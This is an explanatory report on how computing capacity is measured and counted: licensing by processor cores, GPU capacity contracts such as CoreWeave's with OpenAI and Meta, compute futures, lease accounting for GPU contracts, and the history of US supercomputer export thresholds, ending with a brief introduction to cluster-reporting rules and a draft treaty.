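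### Why vendors distrust software limits

The vendors count physical cores mainly because an administrator can change a software limit within minutes. A customer could give a program eight cores on the day of an audit and 32 for the rest of the year. IBM gives this reason for its reporting rules, writing that core capacity in virtual environments "can be changed on the fly" and that sub-capacity licensing therefore exposes IBM to more risk. Oracle's policy also describes soft partitions as easy to change.

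Customers reply that being able to use a processor is not the same as using it. Fulmer argues that Oracle's reading charges them for use that may never happen. The contract does not define "installed". Under California law, a court would normally give the word its ordinary meaning and resolve any remaining ambiguity against Oracle, which drafted the contract. Fulmer adds that Mars signed its agreement in 2009, before customers widely ran Oracle databases on the VMware technology at issue, so the two sides could not have intended Oracle's reading.

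The customers have the better case on the wording, because it is hard to describe a program as installed on a server that has never held or run it. Oracle's argument has some technical basis, since the servers in a VMware cluster often share the storage that holds a virtual machine's files, and any of them can then start the virtual machine. But this is closer to saying that the program could run on those servers, which a contract could easily have specified.

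Hidden changes are a real risk, but vendors can address it without counting every core. IBM accepts the smaller number if there is a continuous record, and Oracle does much the same with Trusted Partitions. The nature of logical allocation alone therefore does not easily explain why Oracle refuses to do this for VMware on a customer's own servers. Oracle may trust its own monitoring software more, and it also has a commercial interest in customers choosing its systems.

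### What each count requires as evidence

An auditor can establish the physical count in the four-server example by inspecting the servers and checking their specifications. The count changes only when someone adds, removes or replaces hardware. However, the count of 128 is 16 times the capacity assigned to the program, and adding a fifth server to the cluster would raise the count to 160 even if the program did not change.

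A count of physical cores must also specify which servers it includes. According to Fulmer, Oracle's position in its strongest form extends to every server connected to the same vCenter, VMware's management program. If a company managed ten such clusters through one vCenter, the eight-core program would count as 1,280 cores and need 640 licences. The narrower reading counts only servers on which the program has run. It again depends on records, because an inspection would not reveal that the virtual machine had spent the previous night on another server.

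To verify a logical count, an auditor has to know how many cores the program had at every moment in the period, and a single reading from lscpu shows only the current setting. IBM's tool monitors continuously, but it runs on the customer's machines, and the customer has a financial reason to report a low number. The ban on altering the tool and IBM's right to audit are meant to make its records trustworthy. Customers also have a reason to keep those records, because without them the count falls back to full capacity, which can cost far more than any extra cores the missing records might have hidden.

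### The example cluster by assignment and by access

Oracle and IBM wrote their core-based terms for ordinary processors, but their two approaches can also be applied to the 2,000 GPUs in the example cluster. In this hypothetical case, Customer A's 600 GPUs are set aside for it, and the operator can restart any other virtual machine on any of the remaining 1,400, at either site.

| | GPUs assigned | GPUs the customer's work could run on |
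|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 600 | 600 |
| Customer B | 904 | 1,400 |
| On-demand customers, taken together | 496 | 1,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3,400 |

Under Oracle's "available for use" argument, Customer B would have 1,400 GPUs, although it rents only 904 and cannot use the others at the same time. The total of 3,400 exceeds the hardware because the same 1,400 GPUs are counted twice. The assigned figures add up, but an outsider would need the operator's allocation records to confirm them.

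## Long-term AI capacity contracts and the accounting test for a lease

Companies that contract for thousands of GPUs over several years have to settle whether they are renting particular machines or buying an amount of processing power that the provider can supply from any machines it chooses. The terms on this point determine what the provider must deliver and help determine whether the customer has a lease, which adds a debt to its balance sheet, or a service contract, which normally does not.

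### What CoreWeave promises OpenAI and Meta

CoreWeave is an American cloud company that rents GPUs to AI developers, often as whole clusters. It has filed some of its largest contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" infrastructure, meaning the customer runs its own software directly on the servers, without a hypervisor from the provider.

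The agreement defines Reserved Instances as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration", as does CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. "Exclusive use" rules out the overbooking that Leaseweb's terms allow. Both agreements leave the amount and type to an order form, so the unit could be GPUs, servers or something else. In the OpenAI agreement, the order form's terms are confidential and prevail over those of any conflicting document.

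The public copies also have gaps, which CoreWeave marks with an asterisk in brackets. In the OpenAI agreement, these include the time allowed for fixing a breach, the limit on liability, the names of approved subcontractors and text at the end of the clause on replacing hardware. In a financing document that Boardroom Alpha has reposted, CoreWeave cites its "Reserved Compute Instance Order Form #1" but leaves out the date and the customer's name.

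According to Lockwood, whose notes draw on CoreWeave's stock market prospectus, customers sign up for four years on average. They pay 15 to 25 percent of the total in advance and the rest monthly. Each month, CoreWeave guarantees them exclusive access to a share of the GPUs, which Lockwood puts at "perhaps 95%".

If Customer A had such a guarantee for its 600 GPUs, the guarantee could mean that 570 GPUs work all month or that all 600 work 95 percent of the time. Both come to 416,100 GPU-hours in an average month of 730 hours. But a training run that needs all 600 GPUs at once could not start if only 570 worked.

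### Replacing hardware and reselling capacity

The OpenAI agreement lets CoreWeave replace hardware with identical or "like-kind" equipment, provided the replacement doesn't delay delivery or make the service less suitable for OpenAI. Any change to a "Technical Specification", a term defined in the order form, needs OpenAI's written consent. If OpenAI refuses, the two companies must meet within ten days to agree on an alternative. So if the order form lists the GPU model as a specification, CoreWeave can swap one H100 for another but cannot supply a different model, even a faster one, without OpenAI's consent.

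Meta has less protection in its main agreement than OpenAI has. CoreWeave may change or remove features, and only has to make commercially reasonable efforts to give notice and to consult Meta before removing any. It may also temporarily suspend Meta's service at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance, security or government demands. It can suspend OpenAI's service only for a few listed reasons, such as a legal order, an agreed outage or unpaid bills, and OpenAI generally does not have to pay for the lost time.

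Meta can also buy "Bulk Credits", which are prepaid credits for on-demand use of CoreWeave's full range of machines. The credits do not correspond to any particular type or quantity of hardware until Meta places a request.

Neither customer may rent or lease the service to others without CoreWeave's agreement. OpenAI may use the servers to provide services to its own customers, such as by selling access to ChatGPT running on the rented GPUs. The restriction on resale limits the multiple counting that resale causes with shared servers, because each machine should have only one tenant.

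The agreement also gives OpenAI most of the control over what the servers do. CoreWeave may record how heavily OpenAI uses them, but it has no right to search OpenAI's data for information that falls under particular laws. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave can only claim compensation and cannot end the contract. A regulator could therefore learn from CoreWeave how many servers OpenAI has and how busy they are, but perhaps not what they compute.

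If CoreWeave ends the contract for another serious breach, such as non-payment, it must keep the service running for a transition period. It may then sell the "Contract Servers" it configured for OpenAI or set them up for a new customer, and it reduces what OpenAI owes by the revenue from the sale or transfer. The list of definitions does not include "Contract Servers", but the clause makes sense only if each Reserved Instance corresponds to an identifiable set of machines.

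### Gigawatts, dollars and unsold capacity

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has several large capacity deals, and public accounts of them use different measures. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to secure up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, a figure that sets a maximum but no minimum.

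SpaceX describes another of these deals in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for access to "compute capacity" across two SpaceX clusters. The passage doesn't specify a number of GPUs or megawatts.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists two more arrangements. TeraWulf, a data center company, has recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. In the other arrangement, a financing company bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that in this structure, investors lend to a company set up to own the asset, and the customer's lease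 payments service the debt.

These measures are hard to convert into one another. At the example cluster's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 401 megawatts could supply about 286,000 GPUs if all of the power reached the computing equipment, but the number would be different for other chips. A monthly fee is even less informative about capacity, because the price of a GPU-hour varies with the chip, the date and the bargaining power of the two sides.

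One contract has no fixed quantity. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes an agreement that requires NVIDIA, through 2032, to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. Verdict adds that the obligation depends on CoreWeave meeting standards for delivery and availability, and calls the capacity both "unsold" and "unused". A GPU that a customer has reserved but leaves idle is unused, but CoreWeave has already sold it, so NVIDIA presumably would not have to pay for it. The amount NVIDIA must buy also falls whenever CoreWeave finds another customer, so adding NVIDIA's potential purchases to existing reservations would count some GPUs twice.

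### Commitments, guarantees and delivery

The law firm Morgan Lewis considers perhaps the most significant risk for customers to be that a capacity commitment may not guarantee capacity. Many cloud agreements only require the provider to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to make capacity available, and let it decide which customers get priority. When GPUs are scarce, a customer may get less than the stated amount even if the provider hasn't broken the contract.

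The customer's promise is often firmer than the provider's. Under many agreements, the customer pays a penalty if it uses less than it committed to, and it has little right to reduce that commitment. The provider may also keep the right to retire a type of instance or move the customer's work to other machines. Customers that must keep their data in a particular country cannot use spare machines elsewhere.

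Morgan Lewis also advises customers to check that predictable shortages do not count as force majeure, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from performing. The OpenAI agreement partly addresses this with a clause that covers events such as war, government restrictions and power failures, along with similar "unforeseeable" ones. If the disruption lasts 30 days, OpenAI may cancel the affected order form and recover prepayments for services it has not received.

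The delivery date can matter as much as the amount of capacity. The main text of the OpenAI agreement does not define when CoreWeave has delivered a Reserved Instance, and leaves the details of each order to the order form. SpaceX increased its capacity for Anthropic in stages during May and June 2026, at a reduced fee. TeraWulf is due to deliver its 401 megawatts across 2027 and 2028, so counting that lease as capacity in 2026 would include computing that nobody could yet use.

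### A futures contract for GPU-hours

A futures contract needs a fixed unit, because buyers and sellers trade it without negotiating the details each time. The American exchange company CME has designed two, one for the H100 and one for the B200, a newer NVIDIA chip. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each at 730 GPU-hours. That is one GPU running for an average month:

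24 × 365 / 12 = 730

Each contract settles in cash against an index of rental prices. If the price of an H100-hour rises by ten cents, the buyer of one contract gains $73. Customer A could offset changes in the rental price of its 600 GPUs with 600 contracts for each month, and CME planned to list contracts for 36 consecutive months, the length of A's reservation. The futures would protect Customer A against a price increase, but they would not supply GPUs if a provider ran out.

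The index must also specify what kind of GPU-hour it measures. In Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*, a commentator named Harrison notes that an "H100 hour" can be many different goods, depending on the chip version, region, type of provider and whether the customer reserves it. CF Benchmarks' own price index covers only one H100 SXM, the version for servers with NVLink, rented on demand, and excludes hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The CME contracts also follow on-demand prices outside the hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Customer A's three-year price could move differently from such an index, which would leave part of its risk uncovered.

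The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has not settled on a definition either. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) uses "compute", "compute capacity" and "compute services" interchangeably. The regulator's preliminary view is that the underlying commodity would typically be access to rented capacity on someone else's hardware, though it could also be a volume of tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model processes. The regulator doubts that computing is standardized enough yet for one unit to replace another, as with most traded commodities.

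CME planned to start trading in compute futures on October 5, 2026, but The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that it would not have approval in time. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reported that the extended review would end on November 9. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, complained about the delay because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for compute futures on November 18 (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026).

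### When a capacity contract is a lease

Until 2019, companies could keep many long leases off their balance sheets. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States, estimated that listed companies had about $3.3 trillion in lease commitments, more than 85 percent of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Under the IASB's standard IFRS 16 and the American standard ASC 842, both issued in 2016, a customer must now record most leases of more than a year as an asset (the right to use the equipment) and a liability (the payments it still owes). This rule doesn't cover service contracts, so whether a customer must record a long contract this way depends largely on whether it meets the definition of a lease.

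Under both standards, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The contract can identify the asset explicitly, for example by serial number, or implicitly, if the supplier makes a particular machine available and has no real freedom to use another.

A supplier's right to substitute the asset can prevent a contract from containing a lease, but only if the right is substantive. The supplier must have the practical ability to replace the asset throughout the period of use, which means the customer cannot prevent the replacement and other assets are available or obtainable within a reasonable time. The supplier must also expect to gain more from the replacement than it costs. A right to replace equipment only for repairs or a technical upgrade, or only from a certain date, is not substantive.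 If the customer cannot readily tell whether the right is substantive, the customer must assume it is not. Leaseweb's right to supply an equivalent dedicated server would therefore not by itself prevent a lease.

Part of a larger asset can qualify as the identified asset in a lease if it is physically distinct, such as one floor of a building. A share that is not physically distinct qualifies only if it is substantially all of the asset's capacity. Neither IFRS 16 nor ASC 842 gives a percentage for this step, although ASC 842 accepts 90 percent as a reasonable reading of "substantially all" in a different test.

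Both standards illustrate the rule with a fiber-optic cable. A customer that gets three specified fibers for 15 years, and decides how to use them, has a lease. If the customer instead gets capacity equal to three of the cable's 15 fibers and the supplier decides which fibers carry the data, the contract is for a service, even though the customer may be able to send the same amount of data.

Once there is an identified asset, the customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using it. The customer must also have the right to direct its use, which mainly means deciding how and for what purpose to use it. A supplier can operate and maintain the equipment without having this right. It can also impose limits that protect its property or keep it within the law. (If the contract or the design of the asset fixes these decisions in advance, the test instead considers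 who operates the asset or who designed it.)

Another example in both standards resembles a GPU contract. A supplier installs an identified server at the customer's premises for three years and may replace it only if it malfunctions. The customer decides how to use the server in its business and what data to store on it. This arrangement is a lease, even though the supplier maintains the server.

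### Customer A with 75 named servers

Suppose Customer A's contract lists the serial numbers of 75 servers at Site 1, with eight GPUs each. The operator may replace a server only when it fails. Customer A installs its own software, chooses which models to train and can leave the machines idle. The operator provides electricity, cooling and repairs, and forbids illegal uses.

The serial numbers identify the assets, and the right to replace failed servers does not change that. No other customer can use the servers during the three years, so Customer A gets substantially all the benefits. A also decides what the servers compute, and the operator's ban on illegal uses only limits those decisions. A therefore has a lease under both standards, even though the servers are in the operator's building and the operator's staff maintain them.

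Assume A pays $2 per GPU-hour, whether or not it uses the GPUs. Its monthly payment is:

600 × 730 × $2 = $876,000

Over 36 months this comes to $31.5 million. The lease liability is lower because it discounts future payments for interest. At 8 percent a year, with payments at the end of each month, it is about $28.0 million on the first day.

Part of the price pays for electricity and maintenance, which are services. If these make up a quarter of the price and Customer A separates them from the lease, it records a liability of $21.0 million. Both standards also let a customer treat the whole payment as part of the lease, which gives the $28.0 million liability.

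### Customer A with any 600 GPUs

Now suppose the operator promises A 600 H100-class GPUs, but the contract names no servers. The operator can choose any of its 2,000 GPUs and change its choice at any time. It can move A's work with software at almost no cost, and regularly does so to clear servers for maintenance or make room for another large customer. The price is the same, and A always has 600 GPUs.

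This contract is not a lease because the operator can replace the machines throughout the three years and gains from doing so, which means there is no identified asset. A has a service contract even though it alone decides what to run. Unlike a share of a cable, a whole GPU or server is physically distinct, so it could be an identified asset if the operator did not have this right to replace it.

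| | 75 named servers | Any 600 GPUs, freely exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs available to Customer A | 600 | 600 |
| Total payments over three years | $31.5 million | $31.5 million |
| Accounting treatment | Lease | Service |
| Lease liability on the first day | $28.0 million, or $21.0 million without services | None |

A contract that leaves out the serial numbers can still contain a lease. The 600 GPUs may need a fast network between them, and moving A's work to other servers may interrupt a training run, for which the operator would have to compensate A. Customer A and Customer B together occupy 1,104 of the 1,200 GPUs at Site 1, leaving only 12 servers there outside their contracts. If the operator could not realistically move A, or would lose money by doing so, the servers it first assigned would be identified assets and the contract would contain a lease.

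The timing of the supplier's benefit also matters. In 2023 the committee that interprets the IASB's standards considered a ten-year contract for 100 batteries for electric buses. The supplier could replace a battery at any time, but the committee assumed that the supplier would not profit from doing so until the battery was at least three years old. It concluded that each battery was an identified asset, because the supplier's right to replace it was not substantive throughout the period of use. By the same reasoning, an operator that expects to gain from replacing A's servers only in the third year does not have a substantive right to replace them.

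If A bought 30 percent of the cluster's processing time and a scheduler spread its jobs over all 2,000 GPUs, A would have the equivalent of 600 GPUs but no physically distinct part of the cluster. The contract would be for a service, whether or not the operator profits from moving the jobs.

### How the test applies to the published contracts

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI has several features of a lease. OpenAI gets exclusive use, runs its own software and decides what to compute, and the termination clause refers to servers that CoreWeave has configured for OpenAI. The label "Services" does not determine whether the contract is a lease, because the test depends on the parties' rights. However, CoreWeave may make like-kind substitutions. Whether that right is substantive depends on CoreWeave's spare hardware, the cost of moving OpenAI's work and the order form, so outsiders cannot complete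 the test from the main agreement.

Meta's Bulk Credits are easier to classify because there is no identified asset as long as they give access to a range of on-demand machines and reserve none. There is also no identified asset when a company buys an AI model's answers over the internet, because the provider decides which chips produce them.

The length of a lease also affects whether it appears on the customer's balance sheet. Either party can end the SpaceX agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. If the agreement contained a lease and neither side faced a significant penalty for leaving, the enforceable period would be only about 90 days. Both standards let customers keep leases of up to 12 months off the balance sheet. The customer might therefore record no lease liability at the start, even though payments at the full rate from July 2026 through May 2029 come to about $43.8 billion.

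A customer also records no lease liability until the supplier makes the asset available. A lease signed in 2026 for a building due in 2028 can therefore commit the tenant to billions of dollars of payments that at first appear only in the notes to its accounts.

### Why the standard setters drew the line there

The IASB distinguished leases from services because a lessor has already delivered the equipment, so the customer controls a resource and owes the payments for it. A service provider still has to perform, and the customer normally owes money only for what it has received. If the supplier is free to choose which asset to use, the supplier controls it. The IASB wanted to disregard substitution rights that a supplier is unlikely to use, because otherwise a company could keep a lease off its balance sheet by adding a clause that changes nothing in practice.

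It excluded shares that are not physically distinct for a related reason. Someone who has 20 percent of a pipeline's capacity usually cannot decide how to operate the pipeline, because those decisions affect all of it. Including such shares would also have forced companies to search ordinary service contracts for leases, and they would usually have concluded that there were none. The American board adopted the same definition.

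This reasoning fits an overbooked server well, but it is weaker for Customer A's 600 exchangeable GPUs. A always decides what they compute, no one else can use them, and A may not notice when the operator changes the machines. A bank considering a loan to A would care about the $31.5 million whether the contract is a lease or a service, but it would have to look for a service commitment in the notes.

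The timing of the expense can also differ. Under IFRS 16, the $28.0 million lease would cost A about $11.2 million in the first year and $9.8 million in the third, because interest is highest at the start. The service would cost $10.5 million every year. Under ASC 842, an operating lease also has an even annual expense, although the liability still appears on the balance sheet. If the payments are worth nearly as much as the equipment, ASC 842 treats the contract as a finance lease, and the expense is higher at the start, as under IFRS 16.

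In an operating lease, the operator keeps the servers on its balance sheet while A records a right to use them, so both companies report assets based on the same 600 GPUs. Anyone who estimates chip holdings from company accounts has to decide which asset to count. Under certain conditions, ASC 842 also allows a supplier to report a contract that combines a lease with services as a service if the services are the larger part, even when its customer reports a lease.

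## Export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s and 2000s

From 1991 to 2006, the United States decided which computers needed an export licence by calculating the theoretical speed of each machine. A buyer could link many machines below the limit into a cluster that exceeded it. The export rules mostly didn't cover such clusters, even after officials replaced the formula in 2006.

### How the first formula worked

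During most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the US government, describes how personal computers made this impossible. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them, and in 1985 the US Commerce Department freed the first models from control. In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named models of the fastest computers. In 1991, they replaced the list with a limit on composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

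To calculate CTP, an exporter first rated each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit in a processor:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

R is the element's rate in millions of operations per second, and WL is the length of the numbers in bits. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds. The exporter used whichever length gave the highest result, then added up the elements from fastest to slowest:

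CTP = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + ... + Cn × TPn

The coefficient C depended on how closely the elements were connected. For elements that shared memory, it was 0.75. For elements with separate memory, it fell as their number grew:

| Position of the element | C, with links of at least 20 megabytes per second |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| 257th and later | 0.30 |

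With slower links, C fell in proportion to link speed, but the 2nd to 12th elements kept the full 0.75 if they were fast enough. These coefficients come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which kept the old formula for certain chips.

Take a computer with 128 elements of 1,000 MTOPS each, all with separate memory and fast links:

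1,000 + 31 × 750 + 32 × 600 + 64 × 450 = 72,250

Its CTP is 72,250 MTOPS, compared with a plain sum of 128,000. If the links run at only 10 megabytes per second, the CTP is 40,750.

The CTP formula dealt in detail with networks inside a computer, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters in practice did not use it to add up the ratings of computers connected by industry-standard networks such as Ethernet. A cluster of 128 separate computers on such a network, each rated at 1,000 MTOPS, had an official rating of 1,000 MTOPS.

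### Ordinary processors overtook the limits

The limits rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed them repeatedly. The 1991 and 1994 figures below come from Goodman and colleagues, and the later figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002). "Tier 3" was a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

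| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195, the definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | For tier 3, 2,000 for military users and 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | For tier 3, 28,000 for all users |
| January 2002 (announced) | For tier 3, 190,000, up from 85,000 |

The limits rose mainly because ordinary processors were getting faster. When it explained the 1999 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that companies planned to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000. One such chip would have exceeded the 1994 limit for a supercomputer. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 that fall.

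The government therefore set its limits by forecasting what would soon be on general sale. It chose 28,000 because it expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. Such forecasts could be wrong. The government raised the limit to 190,000 because it expected servers with 32 processors to become common, but IT World Canada reported that GAO had found only one company out of ten that had such a system based on Intel's Itanium chip.

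### The range in which a limit could work

Goodman and colleagues tried to find a sounder way to choose a limit. They argued that controls made sense only if important military problems required fast computers, hostile countries had the expertise to work on those problems, and governments could control the computers. A useful limit had to be high enough for governments to enforce and low enough to cover the computers those problems required.

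The study put the lowest enforceable limit in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Governments could not stop the spread of machines below that level because they were too small, too numerous and sold through too many channels. The study also found a group of military research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting, starting at about 10,000. An enforceable limit that covered both groups therefore had to fall in a narrow range below about 7,000 MTOPS.

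The range was also narrowing. The study projected that the lowest enforceable limit would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. More demanding applications would remain above it, but many of the applications that had justified the controls would fall below it. Critics objected that the study gave little empirical evidence for its conclusions about which computers governments could control.

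These estimates largely left out clusters, which the study "only minimally considered" beyond what the rules already covered. It recommended separate research on networked systems, because a single number such as CTP described them poorly and governments could not easily control them. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly difficult to identify military applications that clearly met all three conditions.

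The government also had trouble controlling single machines above the limit. Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to decide whether a tier 3 customer was civilian or military, and so whether they needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In 1997, companies exported several high-performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. These violations depended on who the user was, which a more accurate measure of speed would not have revealed. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling such computers to countries of concern.

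### Clusters above the limit

In December 2000, GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. People had already built clusters from readily available parts that were rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President had set that August. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported this figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had confirmed it in February 2000. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

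Building a cluster did not require rare skills or much extra money. Livermore estimated that linking the computers added 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming methods. Each computer in a shipment could be far below the limit, so the export records would not show that the buyer was assembling a supercomputer.

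The figure of 70,000 needs some caution because GAO itself warned against multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of processors in a cluster, since processors lose time distributing tasks and exchanging results. Livermore found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers sold as single systems. GAO also did not establish how much military work hostile countries did on clusters. The 1998 Stanford study had asked US security agencies which countries could use fast computers productively, and for which applications, but had received few answers.

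The President's reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters but did not mention that some had exceeded the new limits. GAO objected that this omission hid the main weakness of the controls. It collected 12 ideas for improving or replacing them, most of which did not solve the clustering problem. One was to rate a computer by the highest performance its buyer could reach through upgrades. A computer with four processor slots would count as a four-processor machine even if it shipped with one processor. This would cover later upgrades but not links to other computers. Another idea was to restrict network equipment, but factories around the world already made it.

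Counting processors would have been simpler than calculating MTOPS, but the advisers found that the industry did not agree on what a processor was. The government could also have made the rules consistent by raising the limit to the level that clusters had reached, but it would then have given up control of all individual machines below that level.

### The case for controlling the fastest machines

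Defenders of the controls replied that a cluster could not replace an integrated supercomputer for every task. Clusters suit problems that computers can work on in separate parts while exchanging few results. Some problems do not divide this way, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than a cluster can produce them. GAO accepted that limits on single machines could still be effective for such military work. However, the President's report of August 2000 did not identify the applications that still needed traditional supercomputers, so outsiders could not judge their importance.

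Running a cluster was also harder than building one. Without software from a computer maker, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labor was cheap. Goodman and colleagues argued that forcing an adversary to spend more time and money also served US interests, even if the adversary eventually got the computing power. They added that the extra time and money required shrank quickly for machines below the enforceable limit.

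In 2006 the Defense Department defended the controls on narrower grounds, writing that they could not prevent an adversary from doing military research and "can only limit access to the most efficient and reliable computers". This goal is more defensible than denying a country a given amount of computing power, because a country that builds a cluster of ordinary machines does not gain access to the most efficient and reliable ones by doing so.

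### Adjusted peak performance

The Commerce Department convened a panel of experts in 2004, and the panel agreed on a new measure called adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinated export controls, adopted it in December 2005. The United States put it into effect in April 2006:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). Exporting a computer rated above 0.75 WT to a tier 3 country generally required a licence.

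This change fixed several faults of CTP. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications, whereas CTP sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design. CTP had also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed quickly for video and sound, and so had overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. (TPP, the later measure for AI chips, includes short numbers because AI models use them.) The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 roughly reflected the share of peak speed that the two kinds of computer achieved in real applications.

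The Bureau's guide shows that the problem with clusters remained. It rates ordinary servers with four processors each, where every processor runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two operations per cycle. Each processor contributes 0.00156 WT:

2.6 × 2 / 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.00156

Cray's XT3 supercomputer used processors with the same rating but connected them through Cray's own network.

| System | Processors | APP |
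|---|---|---|
| One server | 4 | 0.00624 WT |
| 256 servers on Ethernet | 1,024 | 0.00624 WT |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | 1.597 WT |

The XT3 would exceed the limit with 481 processors. The Ethernet cluster could grow indefinitely without exceeding it, because its APP equaled that of its fastest server. The guide treated InfiniBand, now common in AI clusters, the same way as Ethernet. It also rated computers as shipped, so processors that a customer could pay to activate later did not count until activated.

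The 2006 rule did cover some components for building larger systems, such as circuit boards specially designed to combine processors beyond the limit. It also covered special equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but exempted the controllers that attach a computer to an ordinary network.

The Bureau deliberately left out clusters. It explained that the limit of 0.75 WT took account of the computing power that Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already provided. The Commerce Department noted that 360 of the world's 500 fastest listed computers were clusters in November 2005. The new measure therefore identified specialized supercomputers more accurately, but did not improve on the old one as a measure of how much computing power a country could assemble.

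GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over other limits, because they had not documented their reasoning. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that 28 of 29 computers licensed with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that many of them were already obsolete or soon would be. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government could still be useful to another country's military. Ten years later, the government raised the APP limit again.

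### The example cluster under the 2006 rule

Applied to the example cluster, the 2006 formula gives each H100 an APP of about 20.1 WT. This assumes the chip's 64-bit rate of 67 trillion operations per second and the weight for non-vector processors. A server with eight of them has 160.8 WT, leaving out its CPUs. If a standard network such as InfiniBand connects the servers, the results are:

| | APP under the rule | Sum of all GPUs |
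|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 160.8 WT | 12,060 WT |
| Customer B | 160.8 WT | 18,170 WT |
| On demand | 160.8 WT | 9,970 WT |
| Whole cluster | 160.8 WT | 40,200 WT |

Each server far exceeds the 2006 limit, so exporting even one to a tier 3 country would have required a licence. But the official rating would be the same for one server as for all 250.

### Limits per machine

A limit per machine can keep a buyer from obtaining a particular kind of integrated computer, but it cannot cap the buyer's total computing power if machines below the limit are plentiful, standard networks can connect them and the work can be divided. Officials could find that total only by adding up purchases from different sellers over several years or inspecting the finished cluster. This history is weaker evidence against limits on parts that only a few companies can make, because the clusters of the 1990s used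 computers and network equipment that buyers could get almost anywhere.

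## Thresholds on computing clusters: the 2023 US order and a draft treaty

The export limits of the 1990s and 2000s rated computers one machine at a time and so mostly missed clusters. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which counted the cluster as a whole. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone with a very large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, but did not limit cluster size.

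President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, a Commerce Department proposal and a California bill had adopted most of its definition. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty. The treaty would set a far lower limit than the order's and allow clusters above it only in monitored buildings.

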